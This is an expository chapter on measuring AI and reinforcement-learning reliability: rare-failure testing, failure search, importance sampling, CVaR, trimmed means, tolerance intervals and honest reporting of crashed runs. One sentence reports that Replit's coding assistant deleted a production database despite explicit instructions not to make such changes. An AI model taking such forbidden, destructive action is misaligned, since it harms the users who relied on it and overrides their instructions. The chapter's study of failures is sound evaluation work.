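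An acceptable system can also fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit of 1%, the system has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. With a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. An acceptable system is more likely to pass if the test uses more runs and allows a few failures.

### Searching for failures

A tester who can't do enough runs to see a rare failure can instead look for conditions that make the system fail. Uesato and colleagues tested this on two kinds of trained agents. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if it fell. The tester could choose the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the body's initial pose) but could not control the other random events in an episode.

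Failures of the finished agents were too rare to learn from, so the researchers used records from training, when earlier, weaker versions of the same agents failed more often. They trained a small network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

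| | Episodes to a first failure, random testing | Episodes to a first failure, search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The numbers are medians over five agents. By the rule of three, it would take about 330,000 random episodes, more than the standing agent was trained on, to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once. After a shorter random test, evaluators could easily have concluded that it never falls. Random testing took an expected 77 hours to find a failure, while the search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

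The method assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, but a search that relies too closely on old failures can miss others. A simpler search replayed only the starting poses that had caused failures during training. It found no failures for one of the five standing agents, although that agent did fail from other poses.

These agents had finished learning. Searching for bad runs of an adaptive system takes more computation because each attempt requires a complete learning run. The tester also needs to vary something that affects the result in a regular way, such as the order of tasks or the quality of the early data. Seeds are unsuitable because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated random choices, so finding one bad seed doesn't help find another.

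### Avoidable failures in network controllers

Hè and colleagues searched for failures in three controllers that had learned by trial and error. Pensieve picks the quality of streamed video, Sage decides how fast to send data over a network, and Park assigns jobs to servers. For each controller, a second learning program set conditions such as the available bandwidth step by step, within limits an operator would consider realistic. The controller and one or more reference methods ran under the same conditions. The second program's reward was the gap in performance between the best reference method and the controller.

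Under the conditions found by the search, Sage's average loss was 63.8% of the achievable performance, compared with 1.7% under ordinary conditions. Park's was 43.5% (33.5% in a later comparison in the same paper), compared with 0.3%. The failures had recognisable causes. For example, Park sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server under these conditions, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of Park's decisions.

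Because the causes recurred, Hè and colleagues could turn them into simple rules that adjust a controller's action only in risky situations. The first set removed 79–85% of the gaps without harming ordinary performance. They then repeated the search for three rounds, each time learning a new set of rules from all the data collected so far. After that, the losses they could still find for Sage averaged 3.8%.

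Each failure found this way proves that the worst case is at least that bad. The true worst case may be worse, because the search may have missed it or the reference methods may fall short of the best possible result. The search also doesn't give a failure rate, because it selects conditions for being harmful, and the size of the loss doesn't show how often such conditions occur in a real network.

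### From a search to a failure rate

A search makes failures more common than they are in use. Uesato and colleagues' standing agent fell about once in 33 searched episodes but once in 110,000 ordinary ones, so the share of failures in the search would overstate the failure rate more than 3,000 times. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ cᵢ · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

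Here cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability of the run's conditions in ordinary use, and Q(xᵢ) is their probability in the search. If the search picks some conditions 100 times as often as they occur in use, each failure under those conditions counts as a hundredth of a failure. The tester has to know both probabilities, and the search must have some chance of reaching every condition that can cause a failure.

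The website test with 72 trials of each layout makes a good example, because its true failure rate is known to be 1 in 740. In a simulation, a tester could lower every trial reward of the better layout by 0.25 and raise every trial reward of the worse one by 0.25. The two layouts then have equal averages, and half the simulated runs commit to the wrong one. If D is the better layout's observed average minus the worse one's, the weight of a run works out to

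exp(18D − 4.5)

A run that only just commits to the wrong layout has a D of about 0 and counts as 1/90 of a failure. Runs with a more negative D count for less, because such bad luck is rarer in the original problem. The weighted average is again 1 in 740. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 340 runs, compared with 74,000 without the change. The calculation requires the exact distribution of the rewards, which is normally known only in a simulator.

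Uesato and colleagues also used their failure predictor to estimate the failure rate. They tested starting conditions with a higher predicted chance of failure more often, then weighted the results to correct for this. They needed 750 episodes for driving and 15,000 for standing to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 with random testing. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an estimate of the rate has to cover every common way of failing.

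The weighted estimates also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of an agent trained to stand, taken from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the researchers could not rank those 36. With the weighted method, they picked a version over three times as reliable as the one they could expect to pick by random testing.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to language models. They took school mathematics problems and changed the names and numbers to create about 100,000 versions of each. A failure was a wrong result from a majority vote over several answers by the same model. The sampling had four steps:

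1. Draw versions of the problem at random and record which ones the model fails.
2. Make the names and numbers that appear in the failed versions more likely, and draw again, for ten rounds in all.
3. Mix the resulting distribution with the original one, so that every version can still appear.
4. Estimate the failure rate from the weighted results.

The third step limits the weights. If the original distribution makes up 10% of the mixture, no weight can exceed 10, so a single unexpected failure cannot dominate the estimate.

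The method works well when failures have a common cause. In one problem about a juggler, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another problem, the method needed 156 times fewer samples than random testing to reach an equally precise estimate. It saved almost no samples on a problem where the same model's failures were more common and more evenly spread. Most savings fell between these extremes and were more than twofold. On one problem, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a difference that an ordinary test of a few hundred questions would not detect.

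The method needs some observed failures before it can find more. Uesato and colleagues had rejected it because their standing agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures for a reliable estimate. When a million samples produced no failures, they reported an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate. This is higher than the rule of three gives because they used a stricter confidence level. They drew these samples from a store of 16 to 40 answers per version, so a million of them contain less information than a million fresh votes.

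Weighted estimates can be badly wrong if the search rarely reaches some type of failure. Most estimates will then miss that failure and come out too low, while the few that include it will come out far too high. The standard error does little to reveal the problem, because it is calculated from the same incomplete sample. Running some ordinary random tests alongside the search, as Uesato and colleagues suggest, provides a partial check.

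### Extrapolating from milder losses

A tester can also save runs by estimating the chance of a severe loss from the frequency of milder ones, but this requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs lose more than 5 points and 25 lose more than 10, and the tester wants to know how often a run loses more than 60.

If the tail follows a power law, a loss twice as large is four times rarer, and about one run in 1,400 loses more than 60 points. If the tail is exponential, a loss 5 points larger is four times rarer, and about one run in 42 million loses more than 60 points. Both assumptions fit the observed frequencies exactly, so the data are not enough to tell which is correct.

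Theory can sometimes give the shape of the tail. For the algorithms that Fan and Glynn's theorem covers, a tenfold larger regret is roughly ten times rarer over long horizons. No comparable theorem is available for a fine-tuned language model or an agent, and the severe failures may have a different cause from the mild losses. In the extreme case of System B, runs either gain 12 points or lose 60, so a tester who has not yet seen a failure has no milder losses to extrapolate from.

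## What to report besides the mean

System B gains 12 points over its baseline in 95% of its runs and loses 60 points in the other 5%. In a test of 20 runs, the most likely number of failures is one. The table shows common summary statistics for the gains in such a test and in a test with four failures.

| Summary | One failure in 20 | Four failures in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.4 | −2.4 |
| Median | 12 | 12 |
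| Interquartile mean | 12 | 12 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Sample standard deviation | 16.1 | 29.5 |
| Standard error of the mean | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | −60 | −60 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of runs | −24 | −60 |
| Failures (exact 95% interval for the rate) | 1 of 20 (0.1% to 25%) | 4 of 20 (6% to 44%) |

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the runs when ranked by result. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result of the worst x% of runs, for a stated x.

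With four failures in 20 runs, the system does worse than its baseline on average, but the median, interquartile mean and interquartile range are the same as with one failure or none. The mean falls by 3.6 points with each further failure, but a mean of 8.4 could also come from 20 runs that all gain 8.4 points. The standard deviation and CVaR distinguish these cases. The failure count gives the frequency of failures but not their size, since a loss of 11 points and a loss of 60 each count once.

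About 36% of 20-run tests of System B contain no failures. In those tests, every run gains 12 points, so the standard deviation is zero and even the CVaR is +12.

### The spread of runs and the uncertainty of the mean

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. It estimates how far the measured mean is likely to be from the true mean. With 2,000 runs of System B, the standard error would be about 0.35 points, but the standard deviation of single runs would still be 15.7. A reader who mistook "8.4 ± 0.35" for the range of single runs would expect every run to gain about 8 points, but no run does.

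The same mistake is easy to make with learning curves, where researchers often draw a shaded confidence band around the mean. Chan and colleagues note that confidence intervals are unsuitable for measuring the spread of runs because they describe uncertainty about an estimate. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) adds that a mean curve can be fairly smooth even when every run is erratic.

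A confidence interval for the mean can also be wrong. The usual formula, based on Student's t-distribution, gives System B's 20 runs a 95% interval of 0.9 to 15.9, although no run can gain more than 12. The formula assumes roughly normal results and extends the interval equally on both sides of the mean. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by drawing many new samples of 20 from the observed runs, with replacement, and recording the mean of each. Its 95% interval for System B is 1.2 to 12.

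Neither method can account for a failure that did not occur in the test runs. Patterson and colleagues give an example using DQN, a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. About 5% of its runs on a navigation task called PuddleWorld ended very badly. A sample of ten runs includes none of these failures about 60% of the time. In one such sample, four of the intervals they calculated excluded the best available estimate of the true mean. A much more cautious interval included it, but was so wide that detecting a difference from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

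The standard deviation describes the spread of runs, but it doesn't distinguish unusually good runs from unusually bad ones. For example, a System D might be tested on a task where the baseline's score is very low, and gain 4.8 points in 19 runs and 76.8 in one. Its mean gain would be 8.4 and its standard deviation 16.1, the same as in the test of System B, but none of System D's runs lost points.

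Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, discuss an alternative called the semi-deviation, which leaves out every result above the mean:

semi-deviation = √(average over all runs of d²), where d = min(0, result − mean)

The semi-deviation is 15.3 for System B's 20 runs and 3.5 for System D's, but it still measures distance from each system's own mean. Luo and colleagues distinguish measures of variability, which stay the same when every result falls by the same amount, from risk measures such as CVaR, which fall with the results. If every run of System B scored 20 points lower, its standard deviation and semi-deviation would not change, but its CVaR for the worst 5% would drop from −60 to −80.

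### CVaR at two tail fractions

Let q(β) be the result that a fraction β of runs do not exceed. CVaR for the worst fraction α is then the average of these quantiles over the tail:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) · ∫₀^α q(β) dβ

In a set of 20 runs, the worst 5% is one run and the worst 10% is two. System B's CVaR is therefore −60 at 5% and (−60 + 12)/2 = −24 at 10%. At 100% it equals the mean.

The choice of α affects which differences show up in CVaR. At 5%, CVaR is −60 with either one or four failures, because the worst run is the same. At 10%, it is −24 with one failure and −60 with four. A wider tail therefore reflects how often failures happen as well as how bad they are, but it also mixes in good runs. A reader who sees only the −24 might conclude that bad runs lose about 24 points, when they lose 60. Reporting CVaR at two values of α, along with the worst run, prevents this misunderstanding.

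Many papers define CVaR as the average of all results at or below the α-quantile, whereas Luo and colleagues average the quantiles up to level α. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ in a small test. System B's 10% quantile is +12, because only 5% of its runs are below that. Every run is at or below +12, so the first definition averages all 20 runs and gives 8.4, the ordinary mean. Luo and colleagues' definition does not have this problem.

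When the measured quantity is a cost or a delay, high values are bad, so the relevant tail is the upper one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting upper-tail conditional value at risk (CVaR), along with worst-case measures, for safety-critical tasks.

### Measures for training and for use

Chan and colleagues proposed the first systematic set of such measures for reinforcement learning. For each of their three kinds of variation, they measure dispersion (the width of the distribution) and risk (how bad its lower tail is).

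| | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Within a training run | Interquartile range of the changes in performance, in a sliding window | CVaR of the changes from one check to the next; CVaR of drawdown |
| Between training runs | Interquartile range of performance | CVaR of final performance |
| Between rollouts (repeated uses of a finished policy) | Interquartile range of performance | CVaR of performance |

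The first measure uses changes in performance so that steady improvement does not count as instability. Of the two risk measures within a run, the worst single change detects sudden drops, while drawdown from the peak also detects gradual declines. Suppose the success rate at successive checks is 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40. Each change is −5, but the drawdown reaches −20. If the rate instead fell from 60 to 40 in one step and then recovered, the worst single change would also be −20. Drawdown depends on how often the tester checks, because frequent checks catch higher peaks, so comparisons need the same schedule.

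Chan and colleagues chose the interquartile range over the standard deviation because training results are often far from normally distributed, with one group of runs near the starting level and another near the final level. The interquartile range can be zero even when some runs fail, as in System B, but CVaR captures those failures.

They tested five algorithms on simulated control tasks, with 30 training runs per task. SAC and TD3 were about tied for the best median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure during training. After training, both did relatively poorly on the reliability measures, so reliable training did not guarantee a reliable finished policy. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The Atari data had only five runs per game, so any CVaR between runs for the worst 20% or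 less was just the worst run's result.

For these comparisons, Chan and colleagues ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks, which makes tasks with different scales comparable but discards the size of the differences. They also divided each measure by the algorithm's own range of performance. To check whether a bad run did worse than an existing system, a tester should instead apply CVaR to the gains over that system.

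Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, applied several of these measures to programs that defend simulated computer networks, a field where earlier work had reported only the mean reward and its variance. They trained each version 25 times and tested the final policies for 1,000 episodes. In one of their two simulators, programs rewarded only for clear successes or failures, such as keeping every machine safe, were far more stable during training than programs that received detailed scores at every step, with about a tenfold difference within runs.

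To measure variation between runs, Bates and colleagues subtracted the mean, divided by the standard deviation, and then took the interquartile range. If that standard deviation comes from the same 25 runs, the result no longer measures the width of the distribution, because doubling every run's distance from the mean would leave it unchanged.

### The interquartile mean and its critics

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argued for the interquartile mean in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Researchers usually test an algorithm on dozens of games but train it only three to ten times on each, and they scale the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. Scores on a few games can dominate the mean. Two algorithms scored above 50 on James Bond, which alone added about 0.9 to their averages over 55 games.

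The median across games avoids this problem but is imprecise. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games and repeatedly drew smaller samples from the results. Detecting a 25% improvement with the median took 25 runs per game, and a 10% improvement took 100. The median would also stay the same if the scores on nearly half the games were zero. The interquartile mean pools the scores from all games and runs and averages the middle half. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median.

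The argument for trimming extreme results is strongest when those results are good ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the interquartile mean because a few unusually high scores can make an agent's typical performance look better than it is. When the extreme results are catastrophic failures, trimming removes the runs that a reliability test is meant to find.

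Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in almost every environment they tried. In a simulated moon landing, some agents flew off into space. On a task with a cliff, a few learned to jump off it immediately in every episode. They argue that leaving such agents out when evaluating DQN is "simply ignoring its shortcomings". They also report that the interquartile mean was intended mainly for collections of environments, where some tasks are trivial and others nearly impossible.

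Agarwal and colleagues did not propose the interquartile mean as a complete report. To show the tail, they recommend a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of runs scoring above each possible value:

F(τ) = share of runs with a result above τ

If the results are gains over baseline, the height of the curve at τ = −10 is the share of runs that did not lose 10 points or more. In the 20-run test of System B, the curve is at 100% below −60, at 95% from −60 up to +12, and then at zero. System A's curve falls from 100% to zero between about +3 and +7. The curves cross, so neither system is better at every value of τ.

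The profile includes every failure, but a reader can overlook a rare one. One extreme run among 20 can move the curve by at most 5 percentage points, which Agarwal and colleagues count as an advantage. This keeps the curve stable, but a loss of 60 points in one run then appears only as a small gap below the 100% line.

They also suggest the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target. If the target is the baseline, only runs that score below the baseline add to the gap. System B's gap is 60/20 = 3 points, and System A's is practically zero.

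Trimming can change a ranking. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for a program to explore an unfamiliar environment. One variant collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. It ranked second by the interquartile mean of coverage, the share of the environment explored, but fifth by the median, which is usually taken over each environment's average and so includes the collapsed seeds. Yang and colleagues consider the interquartile mean's trimming an advantage because it shows typical performance, but the second-place ranking is misleading for someone who has to solve one of those two mazes.

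Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion in *R2R2*. They tested a method for stabilising training when a program reuses each piece of experience many times. At the highest rate of reuse, the method raised the mean score from 1.02 to 1.24 and the interquartile mean from 0.97 to 1.13. They attribute the larger gain in the mean to the method preventing collapsed runs, which the interquartile mean discards.

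That explanation is plausible, but these averages do not establish it. The interquartile mean also discards the highest scores, and the new method raised some of those. Much of the bottom quarter probably came from two tasks on which the old method did badly in most runs, with averages of 0.40 and 0.55 and fairly small standard deviations. Pooling the tasks before trimming makes a hard task look much like a failed run. Computing CVaR separately for each task would distinguish the two.

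Some researchers also trim runs within a single environment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses nine seeds per environment, drops the two best and two worst, and averages the middle five. With this rule, a method that failed in two of its nine runs could have the same score as one that never failed.

### Tolerance intervals

A tolerance interval is a range that, with a stated confidence, contains at least a stated share of all the runs a system could produce. Patterson and colleagues recommend it for showing variation. As runs accumulate, it approaches the true range for that share of runs, while a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards a single point.

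Suppose a tester makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and uses the full range of n runs as the interval. The confidence that it covers at least a share b of all runs is

1 − n·bⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)·bⁿ

The range from the worst to the best of 20 runs has only a 61% chance of covering at least 90% of all runs. With 95% confidence, it covers at least 78%. Covering at least 90% with 95% confidence takes 46 runs.

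In *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, Paul and Nema (2023) show both kinds of interval for 30 runs of DQN on a task where a car must climb a hill. At one setting, the average return of single runs ranged from −473 to −184. They set their tolerance intervals to cover 90% of runs with 95% confidence. Without an assumption about the distribution, 30 runs are too few for that, since even the interval from the lowest run to the highest gives only 82% confidence.

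A tolerance interval can also leave out failures by design. A central 90% interval omits up to 5% of runs at each end. If System B failed in 4% of its runs, such an interval based on many thousands of runs would contain only gains of 12 points. A one-sided interval is more useful for a reliability test. After 20 runs, a tester can be 95% confident that at least 86% of all runs would do no worse than the worst one observed.

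### What recent papers report

Papers from 2026 use error bars with very different meanings. *Fuz-RL* (2026) reports standard deviations over ten seeds. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 95% confidence intervals over five, and *RL-IF* (2026) reports standard errors over at least three. If single runs had a standard deviation of 10 points in all three cases, the error bars would be:

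| Practice | Error bar |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation, 10 runs | ±10 |
| 95% confidence interval, 5 runs (t-distribution) | ±12.4 |
| Standard error, 3 runs | ±5.8 |

The test with the fewest runs has the narrowest error bar. With three runs and normally distributed results, a range of one standard error on either side of the sample mean contains the true mean only 58% of the time.

All three papers include a conference checklist under which authors should state whether their error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error, and which sources of variation they cover. Authors should also avoid symmetric error bars for asymmetric distributions. The checklist does not include reporting the worst run or the number of failures.

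Some papers do not repeat the training. *Focal Reward* (2026), which trains language models, averages its main results over several evaluations but does not repeat every training run, because of the cost.

Tests of finished agents often use a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts from six combinations of model and scaffold. The success rate varied between runs of the whole test by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, even with random sampling turned off.

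A few studies report the tail. Bates and colleagues give CVaR for the worst 5%, and Zhang and colleagues give the worst run and CVaR alongside the mean. These are only examples, so they do not show how common each practice is.

### Crashed and excluded runs

All these summaries depend on which runs the tester includes. If System B's failed run crashed and the software dropped it, the report would show 19 runs with a mean of 12, a standard deviation of zero and no failures.

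Software for testing agents often drops runs in this way. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents and found that none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score. The audit has 51 entries because one repository handles failures in two ways. In 31 entries, the software dropped failures without a visible count; in 11, it included them in the score without marking them; and in 9, it recorded them somewhere else.

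Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish the full record of each run together with a "drops manifest", a list of what each reported score leaves out and why. When they rescored existing records under different rules, the results changed by up to 20.9 percentage points.

A report should start from the number of runs the tester began. A crash counts as a failure if it would leave people without a working system in actual use. If the cause was clearly external, such as a power cut at the test site, the tester can exclude the run but should report it and give the failure count with and without it. With 18 successful runs and two unexplained crashes, between 0 and 2 of the 20 runs were failures.

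Time limits can also hide failures. Patterson and colleagues tested another algorithm on the hill-climbing task with different limits on episode length. With a limit of 200 steps, a car that never reached the top lost only 200 points before it started again, so the algorithm looked better and less variable than with a limit of 10,000 steps. A report should state any such limit.

### A model report for Systems A and B

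The following report uses 20 hypothetical runs of each system. The gains are in percentage points of tasks completed, and the intervals for the means come from bootstrapping.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Current system, run in the same 20 environments | Same |
| Failure threshold | Loss of more than 10 points, fixed before the test | Same |
| Runs started, finished, excluded | 20, 20, 0 | 20, 20, 0 |
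| Gain in every run | 3.0, 3.6, 3.9, 4.1, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.7, 5.9, 6.1, 6.4, 7.0 | +12 in 19 runs, −60 in run 14 |
| Mean gain (95% interval) | 5.0 (4.6 to 5.4) | 8.4 (1.2 to 12) |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 16.1 |
| Worst run | +3.0 | −60 |
| CVaR, worst 5% and worst 10% | +3.0 and +3.3 | −60 and −24 |
| Failures (95% interval for the rate) | 0 of 20 (0% to 17%) | 1 of 20 (0.1% to 25%) |
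| Failed runs | None | Run 14: completed 11% of tasks; baseline completed 71% |

The table needs a short account of run 14. It could read: "A search tool was unavailable during the first three tasks. The system stored a note that the tool did not work and never tried it again, although the tool was working from the fourth task on. A repeat run with the same seed and the tool available from the start gained 12 points." With this account, a developer can look for a remedy, and a buyer can judge whether such outages are likely. If the tester cannot find the cause, the report should say so.

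The report shows that System B can fail badly and that its runs vary far more than System A's in this test. It does not establish which system has the higher mean, because System A's whole interval lies inside System B's. It also does not establish that System A fails less often, because if both systems had the same failure rate, a single failure among the 40 runs would be equally likely to occur in either.

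Listing every result also lets readers apply their own threshold. Someone who cannot accept any loss can count the runs below zero, and someone who needs a gain of at least 4 points can see that three of System A's runs fell short. Agarwal and colleagues published every run from their experiments and urged other researchers to do the same. With hundreds of runs, a report can plot one dot per run and provide the full list in a separate file.

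## When a steady moderate gain is the better choice

System B's mean gain is 8.4 points and System A's is 5, so a user who cares only about the average and trusts these figures should choose B. There are still several arguments for choosing A, and the two systems are simple enough that we can calculate how strong each argument must be to justify that choice.

### How easily B's mean falls below A's

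If B fails with probability p and a failed run loses L points, its mean gain is 12(1 − p) − pL. This equals A's 5 points when

L = 7/p − 12

| B's failure rate | Loss per failure at which A and B have the same mean |
|---|---|
| 25% | 16 |
| 9.7% | 60 |
| 5% | 128 |
| 1% | 688 |
| 0.1% | 6,988 |

If each failure loses 60 points, B has the lower mean once its failure rate passes 9.7%. A 20-run test can't rule this out, because one failure in 20 is compatible with a rate of up to 25%, which would give B a mean of −6. A system with a 9.7% failure rate would fail at most once in about 41% of 20-run tests. An 80% chance of detecting B's true lead of 3.4 points would require about 170 runs of each system, by the formula for comparing two means.

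Having only a few runs also weakens the case for A. Someone who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely would put B's failure probability at 2/22, or 9.1%, after one failure in 20 runs. B's expected gain would then be about 5.5 points. By the same reasoning, A's failure probability would be 1/22 after 20 runs without a failure. If A's failures also lost 60 points, its expected gain would be only about 2 points. A short test therefore favours A only if there is some other reason to believe A doesn't fail, such as a design that limits how far it can move from the baseline.

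The score may also understate the harm. At B's failure rate of 5%, A has the higher mean if the true harm of a failure exceeds 128 points. The scale runs only from 0 to 100, so the score can't capture all of that harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A benchmark that counts completed tasks would record this as one failed task.

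### When results compound

So far, the results of separate runs have simply added up. They multiply instead if each period starts from where the last one ended, as when a business reinvests its earnings. Suppose A and B gain or lose the same numbers as percentages per period. The long-run growth rate then depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor:

0.95 · ln(1.12) + 0.05 · ln(0.40) = 0.062

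This corresponds to growth of 6.4% per period for B, compared with 5.0% for A. B still grows faster, but its lead has shrunk from 3.4 percentage points to 1.4. The failure rate at which A overtakes it falls from 9.7% to 6.3%. Over 20 periods, A multiplies the starting amount by about 2.65. B's result depends on the number of failures:

| B's failures in 20 periods | Chance | Starting amount multiplied by |
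|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 9.6 |
| 1 | 38% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 19% | 1.2 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.44 or less |

If a failure removes more than about 69% of the current amount, A grows faster, although B's mean gain per period is still 7.9% at that point. If a failure removes everything, B's mean gain per period is 6.4%, and its expected result after 20 periods is 3.5 times the starting amount, which is more than A's. But B also has a 64% chance of having nothing left by then.

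### Risk aversion

Choosing the system with the highest average logarithm is one example of maximising expected utility. A utility function u(x) gives the value of each outcome x to the user, who picks the option with the highest average u(x). Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), a translation of a work from 1738, is an early source of the idea and uses the logarithm as its utility function. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, explain that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the rule from a few conditions for consistent preferences. One condition is that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.

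A risk-averse person has a concave utility function, in which each additional point is worth less than the one before. In a simple version, every gained point counts once and every lost point counts k times. The average utility is then 5 for A and 11.4 − 3k for B, so A is better if k is above 2.13. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson recalls offering colleagues a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain". His k was therefore above 2, which is close to the 2.13 threshold.

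A smoother version is u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a is the Pratt–Arrow measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, which measures how quickly the value of an extra point declines. A has the higher expected utility when a is above about 0.018. This threshold is fairly mild risk aversion, since someone at that level would need a better than 54.6% chance of winning to bet 10 points at even odds.

### Penalising the spread

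Investors often use a simpler rule that requires only the mean and variance of returns. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, proposed that they treat a high expected return as desirable and a high variance as undesirable. He rejected the rule of considering expected return alone because it would never give an investor a reason to prefer a mixed portfolio. A and B are both efficient in Markowitz's sense because neither has both a higher mean and a lower variance than the other, so the choice depends on how much the user dislikes variation. If the score is the mean minus k standard deviations, A's score is 5 − k and B's is 8.4 − 15.7k, so A scores higher when k is above about 0.23.

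This rule's weakness is that it penalises unusually good runs as well as bad ones. Suppose an upgrade to System A adds 20 points to one run in 20 and changes nothing else. The mean rises from 5 to 6, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to 4.5. With k = 0.5, the score falls from 4.5 to 3.8, so a user who follows the rule would reject the upgrade even though it makes no run worse.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, give an even simpler example. One option pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the other pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. The mean minus the variance is 1.25 for the first and 0.56 for the second, even though the second never pays less. They also calculate that an investor following such a rule would cut their holding of a risky asset from 208% of their wealth (using borrowed money) to 6% when the asset's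 best outcome, which has a probability of 10%, improves from a 5% gain to a 200% gain. Their remedy is to cap payoffs at a calculated limit before applying the variance penalty. In the first example, this caps both options at 2.5, so they get the same score.

The economist Karl Borch concluded from examples like the one below that nobody can sensibly rank options by mean and variance, but Johnstone and Lindley consider this too strong. In their example, one lottery ticket pays 25 or −5 and another pays 45 or −5, with both outcomes equally likely for each ticket. The mean minus the standard deviation is −5 for both tickets, although the second is obviously better. They argue that a reasonable person therefore can't be indifferent between every pair of options with these means and variances, but may still be indifferent between some pairs.

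The semi-deviation, which counts only results below the mean, largely avoids the problem. With k = 0.5, the upgrade to System A raises the mean minus k semi-deviations from 4.6 to 5.3. A still beats B when k is above 0.23, because nearly all of B's spread comes from its failures. *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) proves that the rule never ranks an option above one that every risk-averse person would prefer, as long as k is at most 1. A larger k can produce such rankings. With k above 2, for example, a user following the rule would turn down a free 75% chance of gaining a point.

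The choice of penalty also matters when a system is trained to avoid risk. Luo and colleagues compared nine penalties for variation and found that those based on variance made training unstable. A penalty based on CVaR, the average of the worst runs, gave more consistent results.

### Safety-first rules and CVaR

Some users care mainly about avoiding disaster. A. D. Roy proposed a rule for them in 1952. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes it as choosing the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster, provided that the expected final wealth is not below the disaster level. If a disaster is a loss of more than 10 points, a user following the rule would choose A, which practically never loses that much.

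Whether A or B is the safe choice depends on where the user sets the disaster level. If a company will close unless it gains at least 10 points, B becomes the safe choice, because it gains that much in 95% of its runs and A almost never does.

A related rule is to cap the failure rate and choose the system with the highest mean among those below the cap. With a 1% cap the user picks A, and with a 10% cap the user picks B. The user also needs evidence that a system meets the cap, and the 20-run tests in the model report are too small to show that either system meets even the 10% cap.

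CVaR accounts for how bad a disaster is, which safety-first rules ignore. For the worst 5% of runs, CVaR is about +2.9 for A and −60 for B. A has the higher CVaR for every tail fraction up to about 46%. Beyond that, the tail includes enough of B's good runs to give B the higher CVaR.

### Stochastic dominance

All of these rules require the user to choose a number, such as k or a disaster level. Stochastic dominance avoids this by identifying cases in which a whole class of users would make the same choice. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński define two versions:

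- One option has first-order dominance over another if it is never more likely to miss a target, whatever the target is, and is less likely to miss at least one. Everyone who prefers more to less should choose it. The upgraded System A dominates the original in this way.
- Second-order dominance compares the average shortfall, which is the amount by which results fall short of a target, counting zero when they reach it. An option dominates if its average shortfall is never larger for any target and is smaller for at least one. Every risk-averse person who prefers more to less should then choose it.

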